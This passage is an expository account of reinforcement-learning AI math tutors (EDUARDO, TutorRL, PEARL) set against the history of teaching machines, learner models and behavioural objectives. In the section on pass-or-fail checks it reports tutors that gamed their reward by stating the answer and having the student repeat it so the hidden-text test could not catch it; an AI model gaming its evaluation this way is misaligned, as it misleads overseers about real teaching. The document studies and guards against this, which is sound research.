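Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues countered this by penalizing leaks, and their results varied a great deal with the size of the penalty. Macina and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on TutorRL, published a different approach in October 2026. They argue that the problem is the test. If it rewards telling the answer while a penalty discourages it, the designer has to balance the two. They therefore changed the test so that stating the answer no longer raised the reward. They call both the method and the tutors they trained with it EDUARDO.

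### A new problem, with the tutor's words hidden

EDUARDO tests the student on a variant of the problem. Macina and colleagues built a set of 8,671 pairs of mathematics problems by having Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite existing ones with new numbers or a new story. Gemini then solved each variant without seeing the intended answer, and they kept it only if the two answers matched. They measured how often the simulated student, a Llama model with 8 billion weights, solved each problem unaided in 16 attempts. They rejected variants that the student solved more than 75 percent of the time, and variants much harder or easier than the original.

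The variant of the 85,085 problem asks for the sum of the prime factors of 34,034, which is 50. A student that has only memorised 53, the answer to the original problem, gets it wrong.

During the test, the program replaces each of the tutor's messages with "(hidden)" and leaves the student's own messages in place. The tutor's explanations therefore help only if the student put some of them in its own messages. Macina and colleagues based this rule on research showing that people remember what they produce themselves better than what they only read.

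Some of the pairs are more similar than they look. The numbers 85,085 and 34,034 share four of their five prime factors, because they are 5 × 17,017 and 2 × 17,017. A student whose notes contain the factors of 17,017 has very little left to do on the variant. Another pair is a better test of method. The original gives the equation m² − 2m − 7 = 0 and asks for m² − 2m + 1. Since m² − 2m = 7, the student can get the answer, 8, without finding m. The variant gives r² − 5r − 4 = 0 and asks for r² − 5r + 10, so the student has to use the same trick with different numbers to get 14.

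The reward is based on the student's improvement. If the student solved a share p_pre of the attempts at the variant before the conversation and a share p_post afterwards, then

gain = (p_post − p_pre) / (1 − p_pre) when p_post is higher than p_pre

gain = p_post − p_pre otherwise

The first line divides the student's improvement by the largest possible improvement. A student whose success rate rises from 0.40 to 0.55 has improved by 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, a gain of 0.25. A student who rises from 0.80 to 0.85 also has a gain of 0.25, because 0.05 is a quarter of the possible 0.20. This keeps the tutor from getting a higher reward just because a problem left more room for improvement. If the success rate falls from 0.55 to 0.40, the gain is −0.15. Long replies reduce a positive reward, which discourages the tutor from lecturing.

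### Two pass-or-fail checks

Macina and colleagues added two checks. After each conversation, another language model judges the transcript three times on each check, and the majority decides. If the conversation fails either check, the reward is −0.2, however much the student gained.

One check is whether the tutor hands over the solution. A tutor fails if it states the final answer before the student does, lays out the complete solution so that only arithmetic remains, or names the key method before the student has attempted anything. A hint phrased as a question still counts as telling if it contains the step the student was supposed to find, as in "what do you get when you factor out x?" The tutor may name the method after the student has tried the problem, or demonstrate it on a different example. This rule agrees with the 1972 genetics experiment, in which the same answer was more useful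 to students after they had responded than before.

The other check covers teaching quality. A tutor fails if it says something mathematically false, confirms a wrong step, leaves a student's mistake uncorrected or never tries to teach. This check would probably have caught the TutorRL conversation where the tutor congratulated its student on the wrong answer about the calculator. A tutor also fails if it has the student repeat the tutor's words. Macina and colleagues added this rule because, during development, they found tutors that told the student the answer and then asked the student to say it back. This put the answer into the student's own notes, where the test could not hide it.

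The table gives four imagined conversations with a student whose success rate on the variant was 0.40 beforehand. It leaves out the deduction for long replies.

| What the tutor does | Success afterwards | Gain, and reward without the checks | Reward with the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guides the student well | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| States the solution and has the student repeat it | 0.55 | 0.25 | −0.20 |
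| Asks vague questions | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Confuses the student without saying anything false | 0.30 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

Without the checks, stating the solution gets as much reward as guiding the student. With them, it gets the least reward, less than confusing the student. The checks therefore still act as a penalty, and vague questions still get more reward than a lesson that gives away the solution. Unlike in TutorRL, giving away the solution brings no extra reward that the penalty must outweigh, so Macina and colleagues could use one fixed setting for models with 4, 9, 14 and 27 billion weights.

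### Training without the checks

To measure what each part of the method contributed, Macina and colleagues retrained the 4-billion-parameter tutor, leaving out one part each time. They tested the resulting tutors on 494 new problems, with a different model as the judge. They also gave the tutors 500 MathDial conversations cut off halfway, and a separate scoring model compared each tutor's next reply with the human teacher's.

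| Version of the method | Simulated gain | Conversations that handed over the solution | Replies scored above the human teacher's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| Without the two checks | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Tested on the original problem instead of a variant | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |
| Tutor's words left visible during the test | 0.24 | 13% | 65% |

Removing the checks doubled the share of conversations in which the tutor handed over the solution, but the student's gain hardly changed, and the margins of error for 0.25 and 0.23 overlap almost completely. The 13 percent in the last row is misleadingly low. That tutor often ran out of space during its private reasoning, so more than a quarter of its messages reached the student empty and could not give anything away.

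Macina and colleagues had expected that testing the student on a new problem would make it pointless for the tutor to tell the solution. It did, but they found that "a behavior that costs nothing is not unlearned". The training compares 16 conversations. If the tutor tells the solution in some and guides the student in others, and the student gains equally in all of them, the comparison does not favour guiding over telling.

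Their wording implies that the model already tended to give away answers, but the experiment does not establish this for the model they used. The untrained version gave away the solution in 17 percent of conversations, but 70 percent of its messages were empty, so the figure is not a usable baseline. Training without the checks might have left an existing tendency unchanged or strengthened it. The evidence is clearer for an untrained Qwen model with 14 billion weights, which gave away the solution in 98 percent of conversations. Training with the checks reduced this to 32 percent.

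The simulated gain also failed to distinguish between whole systems that teach very differently.

| Tutor | Simulated gain | Conversations that handed over the solution |
|---|---|---|
| TutorRL, 7 billion weights | 0.13 | 83% |
| EDUARDO, 4 billion | 0.25 | 31% |
| EDUARDO, 9 billion | 0.25 | 25% |
| EDUARDO, 14 billion | 0.21 | 32% |
| EDUARDO, 27 billion | 0.29 | 9% |
| Qwen3.8, 27 billion, untrained | 0.22 | 9% |
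| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.24 | 7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.21 | 5% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro almost never gave away the solution, yet its student gained no more than the student of the 14-billion-weight EDUARDO, which gave it away in a third of its conversations. Even TutorRL's student gained 0.13. Macina and colleagues conclude that much of the gain comes from the student's own attempts and that the gain is a weak measure for ranking tutors. TutorRL gave away the solution far more often here than in the tests by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, where versions trained with a penalty did so in 5 to 25 percent of conversations. The new rules count many more things as giving away the solution, which probably explains much of the difference.

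Program writers had the same trouble with the error rate. It hardly differed between frames that made students think and frames they could fill in at a glance, so Holland and Kemp separately measured how much of the text students needed. Macina and colleagues likewise needed a separate measure of how the tutor got its result. Their measure is less solid than the blackout ratio because it depends on a language model's judgement of a transcript, whereas Holland and Kemp deleted words and counted students' mistakes. A researcher could similarly delete parts of a tutor's messages and check whether the student's replies got worse. If the student answered just as well without the explanation, the tutor's question had probably given away the answer.

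The ablation has other limits, most of which Macina and colleagues acknowledge. They trained each version only once, with one model size and one random seed, so the results show which behaviour each part affects but do not prove that any part is necessary. The work covers only mathematics, and the variants are close to the originals. A tutor trained against a single simulated student may also become fitted to that student's weaknesses.

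### Training or instructions

Stronger models need less training to avoid giving too much help. Macina and colleagues tested several tutors on TutorMoments, a benchmark that continues scenes from real tutoring sessions with a simulated student. A judge scored each tutor from 0 to 1 on how well it avoided helping too much, once when the tutor was told only to tutor and once when it was told what the judge would look for.

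| Tutor | Plain instruction | Instruction with the scoring criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8, 27 billion weights, untrained | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| EDUARDO, 27 billion | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.67 | 0.97 |

With the plain instruction, EDUARDO narrowly scored best. With the criteria added, every tutor improved, and the two larger companies' models scored higher than EDUARDO. An open model trained this way is useful to someone who wants good tutoring habits without writing detailed instructions. It also used far less time for private reasoning before each reply, which matters when a child is waiting. But a school with access to the strongest models might do as well by writing a better instruction. The scores with the criteria probably overstate how good all the tutors are, because the criteria in effect gave them the marking scheme.

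A tutor can also avoid giving too much help and still teach badly. The human tutors in the TutorMoments sessions told students answers or solved problems with them in about 29 percent of their moves. Macina and colleagues do not regard those tutors as a model to copy, and some of this telling was no doubt overprompting. But a student who has no idea how to begin may need to see a worked solution, and EDUARDO's instructions let the tutor demonstrate on a different example.

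### What real students do with the answers

Telling EDUARDO's simulated student the answer did it no harm because its weights were frozen, so it could not get into the habit of letting the tutor do the work. It answered every question with the same effort and took the test immediately. Human students who are given answers without working for them may stop trying, as Holliday's overprompted students did. Macina and colleagues had to invent a penalty of −0.2 for telling, whereas with human students the harm might show up in the test results.

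Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a field experiment in high-school mathematics classes in Turkey. One group of students practised with a chatbot that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT and would answer whatever they asked. A second group used a restricted version that gave hints and was not supposed to reveal the solution, and a third practised without AI. All three groups then took an exam without a chatbot. Students who had used the unrestricted chatbot scored higher in practice but lower on the exam than students who had practised without AI. The restricted version also raised practice scores and largely avoided the harm to exam scores.

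The practice scores were misleading in the same way as the error rate of an overprompted program. They rose because the chatbot did part of the work, so a teacher who looked only at these scores would have concluded that the unrestricted chatbot was helping. Students who read a frame just closely enough to fill in the blank also got right answers that would not help them later.

The comparison between the two chatbots does not isolate the effect of withholding answers, because the restricted one also had information from teachers about the problems. That information may have made its hints more accurate and better suited to the students' mistakes. To separate the effects, a trial would have to give both chatbots the same information. The restricted chatbot also mainly prevented a loss, which is a lower standard than improving on ordinary practice.

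Other research fits this pattern, though there is little of it. For *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) searched more than 800 papers on AI in schools and found only 20 with strong causal evidence. Students usually did better at mathematics practice, programming and writing with AI help, but results were mixed when they later worked without it. Tools that led students through the reasoning instead of giving direct answers looked more promising than general chatbots. Many of the studies were very short, some only twenty minutes, and none of the strongest ones tested AI tools on pupils in American schools.

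## What the tutor knows about the student

The restricted chatbot in the Turkish trial had information from teachers about the problems, but a hint that suits a problem may not suit the student. If two students add 1/2 and 1/3 wrongly, one may never have understood what a denominator is, and the other may have made a careless mistake. To treat them differently, a tutor needs a learner model, a representation of what a particular student knows that is used to choose the next teaching action. It can be as simple as a count of correct answers in a row, or it can estimate the probability that the student has learned each of a hundred skills.

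### Pace, path and explanation

A tutor can adapt the pace by letting each student move on when ready, the path by choosing which topic or exercise comes next, or the explanation by changing what it tells the student about the current exercise.

Skinner's linear programs adapted only the pace to each student. His disk machine did bring back the frames a student had missed, but in the same words. He could hardly have done more with the answers he collected, because the answers of students who get 95 frames in 100 right barely differ.

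Norman Crowder, a psychologist who had worked on training for the United States Air Force, made more use of students' mistakes. A page in the style of his books might explain how to add fractions and then ask for 1/2 + 1/3, with three possible answers and a page number beside each. The page for 5/6 would introduce new material. The page for 2/5 would explain that 2/5 is less than 1/2, so it cannot be the sum, and that adding the tops and the bottoms separately does not work. The page for 1/6 would explain that the reader had multiplied. Both of the pages for wrong answers would then send the reader back to try again.

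Crowder adapted the path and, to some extent, the explanation, since each wrong answer had its own correction. In the experiments of the 1970s, feedback helped most after mistakes, which fits his design better than Skinner's. But his learner model consisted only of the student's latest answer. A reader who made the same mistake on page 12 and again on page 40 got two unrelated corrections, because the book had no record of earlier answers. A writer also couldn't provide a separate continuation for every sequence of answers, since ten questions with three choices each already allow 59,049 sequences.

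### Teaching as a decision about a hidden state

Unlike a book, a computer could keep a record of each student. In 1960 Ronald Howard, a pioneer of decision theory, published a two-page article suggesting that computers could choose the order of instruction for each student. That year he also published a book on Markov decision processes, which describe a problem by its possible states, the actions available, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the reward that follows. Reinforcement learning researchers later adopted this description.

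Howard's doctoral student Richard Smallwood applied the method to teaching in his 1962 thesis, *A Decision Structure for Teaching Machines*. His computerised machine used students' answers to decide what to present next, and he offered preliminary evidence that its decisions changed as data from more students accumulated. The machine may have been the first to teach real students using a policy learned from data.

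Smallwood's problem was awkward because nobody can observe what a student knows. A student may guess the right answer, or slip and give a wrong one despite knowing the material. Smallwood's doctoral student Edward Sondik worked out in a 1971 thesis how to make good decisions when the state of the world is hidden. The decision maker assigns a probability to every possible state, revises the probabilities after each observation, and uses them to choose the best action. *Where's The Reward?*, Doroudi's talk on the history of this research, quotes Sondik as writing that Smallwood's results on teaching "prompted this research into the general problem". Researchers in artificial intelligence now use the theory for many problems outside education, such as steering a robot whose position is uncertain.

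Richard Atkinson, a psychologist who worked alongside Suppes at Stanford, used a hidden-state model of the student to teach German vocabulary in an experiment published in 1972. In the model, each word is unlearned, temporarily learned or permanently learned for a given student. The student answers correctly in either learned state, so the tutor cannot tell from one right answer whether the student will remember the word. Practice can make a word permanently learned, but a temporarily learned word can slip back to unlearned while the student works on others. Atkinson counted only permanently learned words, which he measured with a delayed test, assuming that students would have forgotten the temporarily learned ones by then.

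Planning a whole course in this way was too difficult to compute, so Atkinson's program looked one step ahead and presented the word most likely to become permanently learned on that showing. The table uses invented numbers to show the choice among three words. One showing gives an unlearned word a 10 percent chance of becoming permanently learned and a temporarily learned word a 40 percent chance.

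| Word | Unlearned | Temporarily learned | Permanently learned | Chance that the next showing makes it permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baum (tree) | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.12 |
| Stuhl (chair) | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.25 |
| Haus (house) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 |

Atkinson's rule selects Stuhl, whereas a tutor rewarded only for the next right answer would select Haus, which the student is certain to get right but has almost nothing left to learn about.

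On the delayed test, students taught by Atkinson's program did 108 percent better than students who saw the words in random order. Students who chose for themselves which words to practise did 53 percent better than the random-order group. Self-directed study is a stronger baseline than random order, and the program's students still did about 36 percent better than the students who used it.

Atkinson also listed four things a theory of instruction needs: a model of how learning happens, a list of permitted teaching actions, a stated objective, and a scale of costs and payoffs. People who build tutors trained by reinforcement learning have to supply the same four. TutorRL based its payoff on an immediate test, whereas Atkinson had already used a delayed one.

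### Bayesian knowledge tracing

Most school subjects consist of skills that students use on many problems, not of separate words. In the mid-1990s Albert Corbett and John Anderson published Bayesian knowledge tracing, a learner model for such skills. It became common in intelligent tutoring systems, the programs that coached students through problems before language models. Their model closely resembles one from the early 1960s in which a student has either learned an item or not.

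For each skill, the model holds the probability that the student has learned it. The calculation needs four numbers: the starting probability, the chance that a student without the skill guesses right, the chance that a student with the skill slips, and the chance of learning the skill from one exercise. Suppose these are 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 for adding fractions, and a student gets the first exercise right. A student with the skill would do so 90 percent of the time and a student without it 20 percent of the time, so the probability that this student already had the skill is

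(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 / 0.55 = 0.82

The student may also have learned it from the exercise, which adds a tenth of the remaining 0.18 and brings the estimate to 0.84. After a second right answer, the same steps give 0.96. Tutoring systems commonly let a student move on when the estimate passes 0.95.

| Answers so far | Estimated probability that the student has the skill |
|---|---|
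| None | 0.50 |
| Right | 0.84 |
| Right, right | 0.96 |
| Wrong | 0.20 |
| Wrong, right | 0.58 |
| Wrong, right, right | 0.87 |
| Wrong, right, right, right | 0.97 |

With these numbers, a student who makes no mistakes moves on after two right answers in a row, the rule Pressey built into his drill machine in 1927. But under the newer method, a student who begins with a mistake needs three.

The estimate depends on the guessing rate, and overprompting changes that rate. If a hint gives away so much that a student without the skill answers correctly 90 percent of the time, a right answer is no evidence that the student has the skill, and the estimate stays at 0.45 / 0.90 = 0.5. A system that still assumes a guessing rate of 0.2 would reach 0.96 after two such answers and move the student on to harder work without having taught the skill.

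Another weakness appears when a student gets several answers wrong in a row. The estimate in this example settles at about 0.11, and a system with a mastery rule keeps setting exercises of the same kind. Beck and Gong described this problem in 2013 and called it wheel-spinning. The learner model doesn't show why a student lacks the skill, so a pupil who adds the denominators gets the same number as one who cannot find a common multiple. Crowder's books responded differently to these two errors. The basic model also leaves out forgetting.

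Someone must also decide what the skills are and label each exercise with them. *Reinforcement Learning for the Adaptive Scheduling of Educational Activities* describes a method that learns how to assign activities to online learners without skill labels. The method compared well with two simpler ways of assigning work when learning gains, number of assignments and dropout were considered together.

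### How well learned sequences taught

Between the mid-1970s and the early 2000s, researchers did almost no work on deriving teaching policies from learner models. Atkinson left research in 1975 for the National Science Foundation, and Howard's students returned to applying their mathematics to other problems. Interest revived with intelligent tutoring systems and the emergence of reinforcement learning as a separate field.

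In 2019 Shayan Doroudi, Vincent Aleven and Emma Brunskill reviewed the experiments from both periods. They found 41 studies, in 34 papers, that compared policies for ordering instruction with real learners and included at least one policy learned from student data. In 21 studies, a learned policy did significantly better than every alternative. Four studies found a benefit only for weaker students, four found that a learned policy beat some alternatives but not others, ten found no significant difference, and in one the learned policy lost. These figures add up to 40, so the breakdown omits one study, but 21 is a little over half of either total.

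Success depended heavily on what the policy had to choose. Learned policies won 11 of the 14 studies of paired associates, such as foreign words and their translations, where learning one item doesn't affect learning another. Two studies found no difference, and both used a model of the learner that left out forgetting, so the policy could not space out its reviews. In the remaining study, the learned policy lost to another adaptive program, which used a more sophisticated theory of memory.

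Results were more mixed when the policy chose the type of activity, such as studying a worked example or solving a problem. Four of the ten studies found a general benefit and four found one for weaker students, mostly compared with choosing activities at random. When the policy had to order connected topics, as in a course on fractions, no study found that it clearly outperformed all the alternatives.

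The reviewers suggest several reasons for this pattern. Psychologists have tested their theories of how people memorise and forget words, but have no comparable general theory of how to order the topics in a course. Vocabulary experiments also usually recruited people new to the language, who had more to gain than pupils already studying the topic at school. Finally, studies with favourable results tended to use weaker comparisons. About seven in ten of them compared the learned policy only with random order or with other learned policies of no proven quality, as did about a third of the remaining studies. Only three of the 15 studies in classrooms found a significant benefit for students in general, and another four found one for weaker students.

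Nearly all of this research concerns the path through the material. The exceptions are studies by Min Chi's group, in which a policy decided at each step of a physics problem whether to tell the student the next step or ask for it. TutorRL and EDUARDO make the same choice, but one of Chi's comparisons was with a policy designed to teach badly, so beating it proved little about good tutoring. The review is therefore much more encouraging for software that schedules vocabulary than for a tutor that learns how to explain.

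### A policy that worked only on simulated pupils

Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill undertook their review after two disappointing experiments of their own with a tutoring system for fractions. They had fitted a statistical model of how pupils learned to records from more than 1,000 pupils. They used this model both to derive new policies for choosing each pupil's exercises and to predict pupils' scores under them on a 16-point test. For one of these policies, Doroudi shows the model's predictions alongside the scores of real pupils and the predictions of two other models, Bayesian knowledge tracing and a neural network trained to predict pupils' answers.

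| Who took the test | Ordinary fixed sequence | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils simulated by the model used to design the policy | 5.9 | 9.1 |
| Pupils simulated by Bayesian knowledge tracing | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| Pupils simulated by the neural network | 9.9 | 8.6 |
| Real pupils | 5.5 | 4.9 |

The predicted gain of more than three points did not appear. The real pupils taught by the learned policy scored slightly lower, though the difference was well within chance. The policy suited the pupils the model described, who differed slightly from those in the schools. Checking the policy against the other two models would have given some warning, since one predicted a small gain and the other a loss.

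It is hard to estimate a new policy's effect from old records by finding students who happened to receive the same sequence of activities, because very few students will have followed any particular one. Two choices at each of 20 steps make more than a million sequences, and the fractions tutor had 155 activities to choose from at each step.

Before their second experiment, with 220 pupils, the researchers tested candidate policies against several models. They chose a simple policy that put the quickest exercises first and skipped skills the pupil seemed to have mastered. Most of the models predicted an improvement of at least one point, but the real pupils averaged 7.97 with the new policy and 8.12 with the old one. The researchers later found a likely cause. Earlier pupils had finished the quick exercises quickly because they had already practised a lot by the time they reached them, and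 pupils who met them at the start took much longer. All the models treated the time an exercise took as fixed, so testing against several of them could not expose the error.

Tutors trained by reinforcement learning run the same risk when researchers train and test them on simulated students. The program writers of the 1960s avoided it by revising their frames in response to real students' errors.

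### What today's tutors keep track of

Adak and colleagues examined 88 studies of language-model tutors. Twenty included an explicit learner model, and 14 of those used it to choose what the tutor did next. Only nine of the 88 combined a learner model, actions based on it, an explicit teaching policy and a measured result.

The other tutors may still have information about the student, because a language model reads the whole conversation before each reply. That conversation includes the student's reasoning, which contains far more information than a list of right and wrong answers. If a student writes "I added the bottoms", the model can identify the misconception, whereas Bayesian knowledge tracing would record only a wrong answer. TutorRL relies on the conversation in this way. So does the finished tutor of Scarlatos and colleagues, which used a separate student model only to score replies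 during training.

A conversation is a poor substitute for a learner model in other respects. It usually ends with the session, so the next session starts with no record of the student unless the developers store one. Nobody can easily check what the language model has inferred about the student. Bayesian knowledge tracing makes predictions that a researcher can check. With the numbers above, it predicts that about 76 of every 100 students with an estimate of 0.8 will answer the next exercise correctly.

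A language model given information about a student may still teach the same way. Adak and colleagues cite a 2025 test by Borchers and Shou in which language models responded only weakly to students' errors and to information about their skills. In another study they cite, tutors of Spanish were told to keep to a learner's level but drifted from it as the conversation went on. A sensible test is to keep the exercise the same, change only the record of what the student knows, and see whether the tutor teaches differently.

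The tutor could also ask the student. The self-directed students in Atkinson's experiment did much better than those who saw words in random order, so people have some idea of what they don't know. Long and Aleven (2016) let students choose their own problems and gave them feedback on their choices, and these students learned more than those whose problems the system chose.

### How lifelike simulated students are

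A learner model can also control a simulated student, as in Chang and colleagues' PEARL system. Many earlier systems simply told a language model to play a student, sometimes with a short character description. That makes it hard to change what the student knows without also changing how the student behaves.

In PEARL, a language model first divides a problem into the pieces of knowledge it requires and links each to its prerequisites. A problem about a discount and a sales tax might need finding a percentage, subtracting the discount, and applying the tax to the reduced price. The student simulator tracks which of these the student has mastered as the conversation proceeds. It also keeps a profile of five traits: activeness, perseverance, comprehension, expression and attention. It produces each student reply in two steps, first predicting what the student will do, such as attempt an answer,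 ask for help or wander off the subject, and then writing the words. A student with little perseverance who has not grasped the tax step might ask to see the answer, while a more persistent one might try and get it wrong.

The tutor receives the problem and the conversation, as TutorRL does, but never this record. The model that judges the finished conversation does take the student's state into account. The reward covers eight qualities, including accuracy, withholding the answer, guidance and adaptation to the student, but includes no test of what the student has learned. One of Google's Gemini models scored the tutor's adaptation at 60.9 out of 100 before training and 73.5 after, and gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which had no such training, 90.0. In blind comparisons of conversations, experienced teachers preferred PEARL to the model it started from, but preferred GPT-5.1 to PEARL.

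Chang and colleagues tested whether their simulated students resembled real ones. They took 1,000 real tutoring conversations from Eedi, an online mathematics service, cut each off just before the student spoke, and had the simulator write the next reply. Experts then judged whether replies came from a student or the simulator, and were right 61.8 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Two older simulators were slightly easier to tell from real students, with experts right 63.3 and 65.3 percent of the time, though the difference between 61.8 and 63.3 percent is small enough to be chance.

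Over 500 conversations, the simulator's students showed all 13 kinds of behaviour the researchers were looking for, while each older simulator produced 11. Simulated students with higher ability settings also answered more questions correctly. This shows that the controls work, but not that real students with those traits would do the same.

Checking whether a simulated student's next reply is convincing is a limited test, because the tutor's training also depends on how the student changes. If the student grasps every idea after one hint, the tutor will learn to give one hint. If the student never forgets, the tutor gains nothing by reviewing earlier material. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that PEARL does not model learning over longer periods. Atkinson's three states were far simpler than PEARL's simulated pupils, but they included forgetting.

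Adak and colleagues separate three questions about a simulated student: whether it behaves like a student, whether its ability matches its description, and whether it responds to teaching as a student would. The third matters most for training a tutor and is the hardest to check. They report that teachers who examined simulated students found their attentiveness, language, emotion and consistency unrealistic. Comparisons with real learners also found that simulated students made different errors and learned differently.

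These faults tend to make the tutor look better than it is. A language model playing a confused pupil may already be able to solve the problem and reveal the solution, so that a poor explanation seems to work. The judge may also have the same assumptions about good tutoring as the simulator and reward conversations that fit them.

Researchers can guard against fitting a tutor to a single simulated student, as may have happened with EDUARDO, by testing it on simulators it did not train with. PEARL improved on its starting model by 11.0 to 14.9 points with three different simulators, which is evidence against a trick that works on only one of them. But a model scored the conversations, and all three simulators are built from language models, which may share the same faults. Several models' predictions for the fractions tutor also agreed fairly well, yet the real pupils gained nothing.

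### Choosing exercises in ten Taipei high schools

The best evidence that a learner model can help students who also have a chatbot comes from a trial in Taiwan. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-month Python course that ended in June 2025. All the students had the same lessons and the same chatbot, which was instructed not to give answers until a student had made a substantial effort. Half the students, chosen at random, did a fixed series of exercises that went from easy to hard in each module. For the other half, an algorithm chose the difficulty of each exercise from four levels.

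Chung and colleagues used a language model to estimate how many serious attempts a student had made at a program. It counted adding a missing check on the input, but not changing the spaces in a line of code. Bayesian knowledge tracing would not have worked here, because students rarely write a correct program on the first attempt. They forget a bracket or misspell a name, and if each failed run counted as a wrong answer, the estimates would show no learning. The language model also rated students' conversations with the chatbot, scoring a student who asked what a line of code meant higher than one who kept asking for the answer.

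From these signals the algorithm estimated three things about each student in each module: the starting level, the highest level the student could reach, and the speed of learning. As in Sondik's theory, it kept a range of plausible values for them and narrowed the range as evidence came in. To choose an exercise, it simulated many possible sequences of difficulty levels, whereas Atkinson's program had planned only one step ahead. It picked the sequence that led to the highest predicted performance, assigned only the first exercise in it, and planned again after the student finished.

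Students took the final exam in person, on paper and without digital devices. Those with the adaptive sequence scored 0.15 SD higher, enough to move an average student from the 50th to about the 56th percentile. The plausible range is wide, from almost nothing to about 0.30 SD. Chung and colleagues equate the gain to six to nine months of schooling, assuming that students normally gain 0.20 to 0.30 SD in a year. That rate comes from general measures of skill, so it is only a rough guide to progress in a Python course.

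The analysis covers 770 of the 1,047 students who took part. It excludes those who dropped out, those flagged for cheating and some who were not comparable with the standard programme. Dropout did not differ significantly between the groups, but losing about a quarter of the participants makes the result less secure than random assignment alone would suggest.

Students in both groups completed almost the same number of exercises. Those with the adaptive sequence got harder exercises on average and had more productive conversations with the chatbot. In a statistical analysis, extra time and extra attempts accounted for nearly all the gain. Chung and colleagues caution that they did not assign students' effort at random, so something else may have increased both effort and scores. They also argue that harder exercises alone cannot explain the result, but their evidence is a pilot with 28 students,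 too few to settle the question.

The trial had several of the features that Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill had associated with success. The algorithm had only four choices, the researchers had set it up with data from real students in the pilot, and many participants were new to the subject. The easy-to-hard sequence was a sensible comparison because such sequences are common practice. But no group received exercises chosen with a simpler learner model, such as a count of failed runs. Chung and colleagues' evidence for the value of the richer signals comes from simulations, and the fractions experiments give reason to distrust simulations.

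Both groups had the same chatbot, so the trial tested an adaptive path, not adaptive explanations. Beginners gained 0.22 SD, while students who started with intermediate or better Python skills gained 0.01 SD. Students in less selective schools also appeared to gain more (0.17 SD) than those in selective ones (0.04 SD).

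## Measurable objectives: what gets taught when the target must be scored

Before a learner model can estimate whether a student has a skill, somebody has to decide what the student must do to count as having it. Writers of programmed instruction did this with behavioural objectives, which state a teaching aim as something the student will observably do. People who train AI tutors make the same decision when they choose a reward.

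### The case for observable aims

The American psychologist Robert Mager explained how to write measurable objectives in a short 1962 book, *Preparing Objectives for Programmed Instruction*. He argued that a good objective names the behaviour that will count as success, the conditions under which the student must produce it and the standard the student must reach. "Understands linear equations" lacks all three, but it could be rewritten as "Given ten linear equations with one unknown, solves at least eight in twenty minutes without a calculator."

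Mager distrusted verbs such as "know" and "appreciate" because people read many meanings into them. A student might show appreciation of music by sighing at Bach, buying records or answering 95 multiple-choice questions on the history of music. A teacher who has not chosen among these cannot tell whether the course worked.

The main argument for behavioural objectives is that they make claims about learning testable. If a teacher claims that a class understands fractions but won't say what a pupil who understands fractions can do, no evidence could count against the claim. The United States Air Force's 90/90 criterion depended on objectives of this kind, because a buyer cannot count the students who have met an aim until somebody has defined what meeting it involves. Objectives also moved the blame for failure from the student to the material. McDonald and colleagues quote Post, who predicted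 in 1972 that this shift would prove to be the movement's most important contribution in the long run. Mager thought that a teacher who gave students a copy of the objectives might have little left to do.

None of this requires Skinner's view of learning as a change in behaviour. Someone who thinks understanding is a state of mind, and behaviour only evidence of it, still needs to see students do something before concluding that they have understood. The two views differ on how to judge a student who does the right thing without understanding it.

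### Subjects cut down to fit a key

Critics complained that program writers chose what to teach by what they could score. McDonald and colleagues report that when a topic had no observable end behaviour, writers redefined it until it had one, and that the new version was often trite. For example, a history teacher might want a class to understand why the First World War began. A writer who needs a scorable answer can turn this into "lists four causes of the First World War", which a pupil can do by memorising four phrases. Macdonald-Ross, a British critic of behavioural objectives, argued in 1973 that such lists of simple behaviours kept teachers and students from exploring a subject in ways that might have suited them better.

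Mager could have replied that the writer chose a poor objective. A better one, just as observable, might ask pupils to read a diplomat's letter from July 1914 and explain what the diplomat feared. But a person has to read and judge each explanation, whereas a machine or a hurried assistant can only compare an answer with a key. Objectives whose answers fitted into a blank were therefore much easier to score. The critics' complaints show that the fault was familiar but don't show how common it was, and the best-documented case concerns a single boy.

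### Benny

Individually Prescribed Instruction (IPI), a school programme developed at the University of Pittsburgh in the 1960s, arranged mathematics as a long sequence of behavioural objectives. Pupils worked alone, largely on programmed material, and took a test on each objective, with a pass mark of 80 to 85 percent. An aide marked their answers against a key.

*Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics* (Erlwanger, 1973) describes a twelve-year-old whom Erlwanger met while visiting a sixth-grade class to help struggling pupils. Benny did not seem to need help. He had used IPI since second grade and was among the few pupils who had finished the most units, and his teacher thought he was one of her best mathematics pupils. But when Erlwanger asked him to write 2/10 as a decimal, he wrote 1.2 instead of 0.2.

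Benny turned a fraction into a decimal by adding the top and bottom and then placing a decimal point, so 400/400 became 8.00. The fractions 4/11 and 11/4 both became 1.5, which did not trouble him. He could turn .5 into any fraction whose top and bottom added up to 5, such as 3/2 or 2/3. He had equally definite rules for arithmetic.

| Exercise | Benny's rule | Benny's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
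| .7 × .5 | Multiply the digits, then count the decimal places in the question | .35 | .35 |
| 8 × .4 | The same | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 3/10 + 4/10 | Add the tops, keep the bottom | 7/10 | 7/10 |
| .3 + .4 | Add the digits, then count the decimal places in the question | .07 | .7 |
| 2 + .8 | The same | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| 6/10 + 20/100 | Add the tops, add the bottoms | 26/110 | 8/10 |

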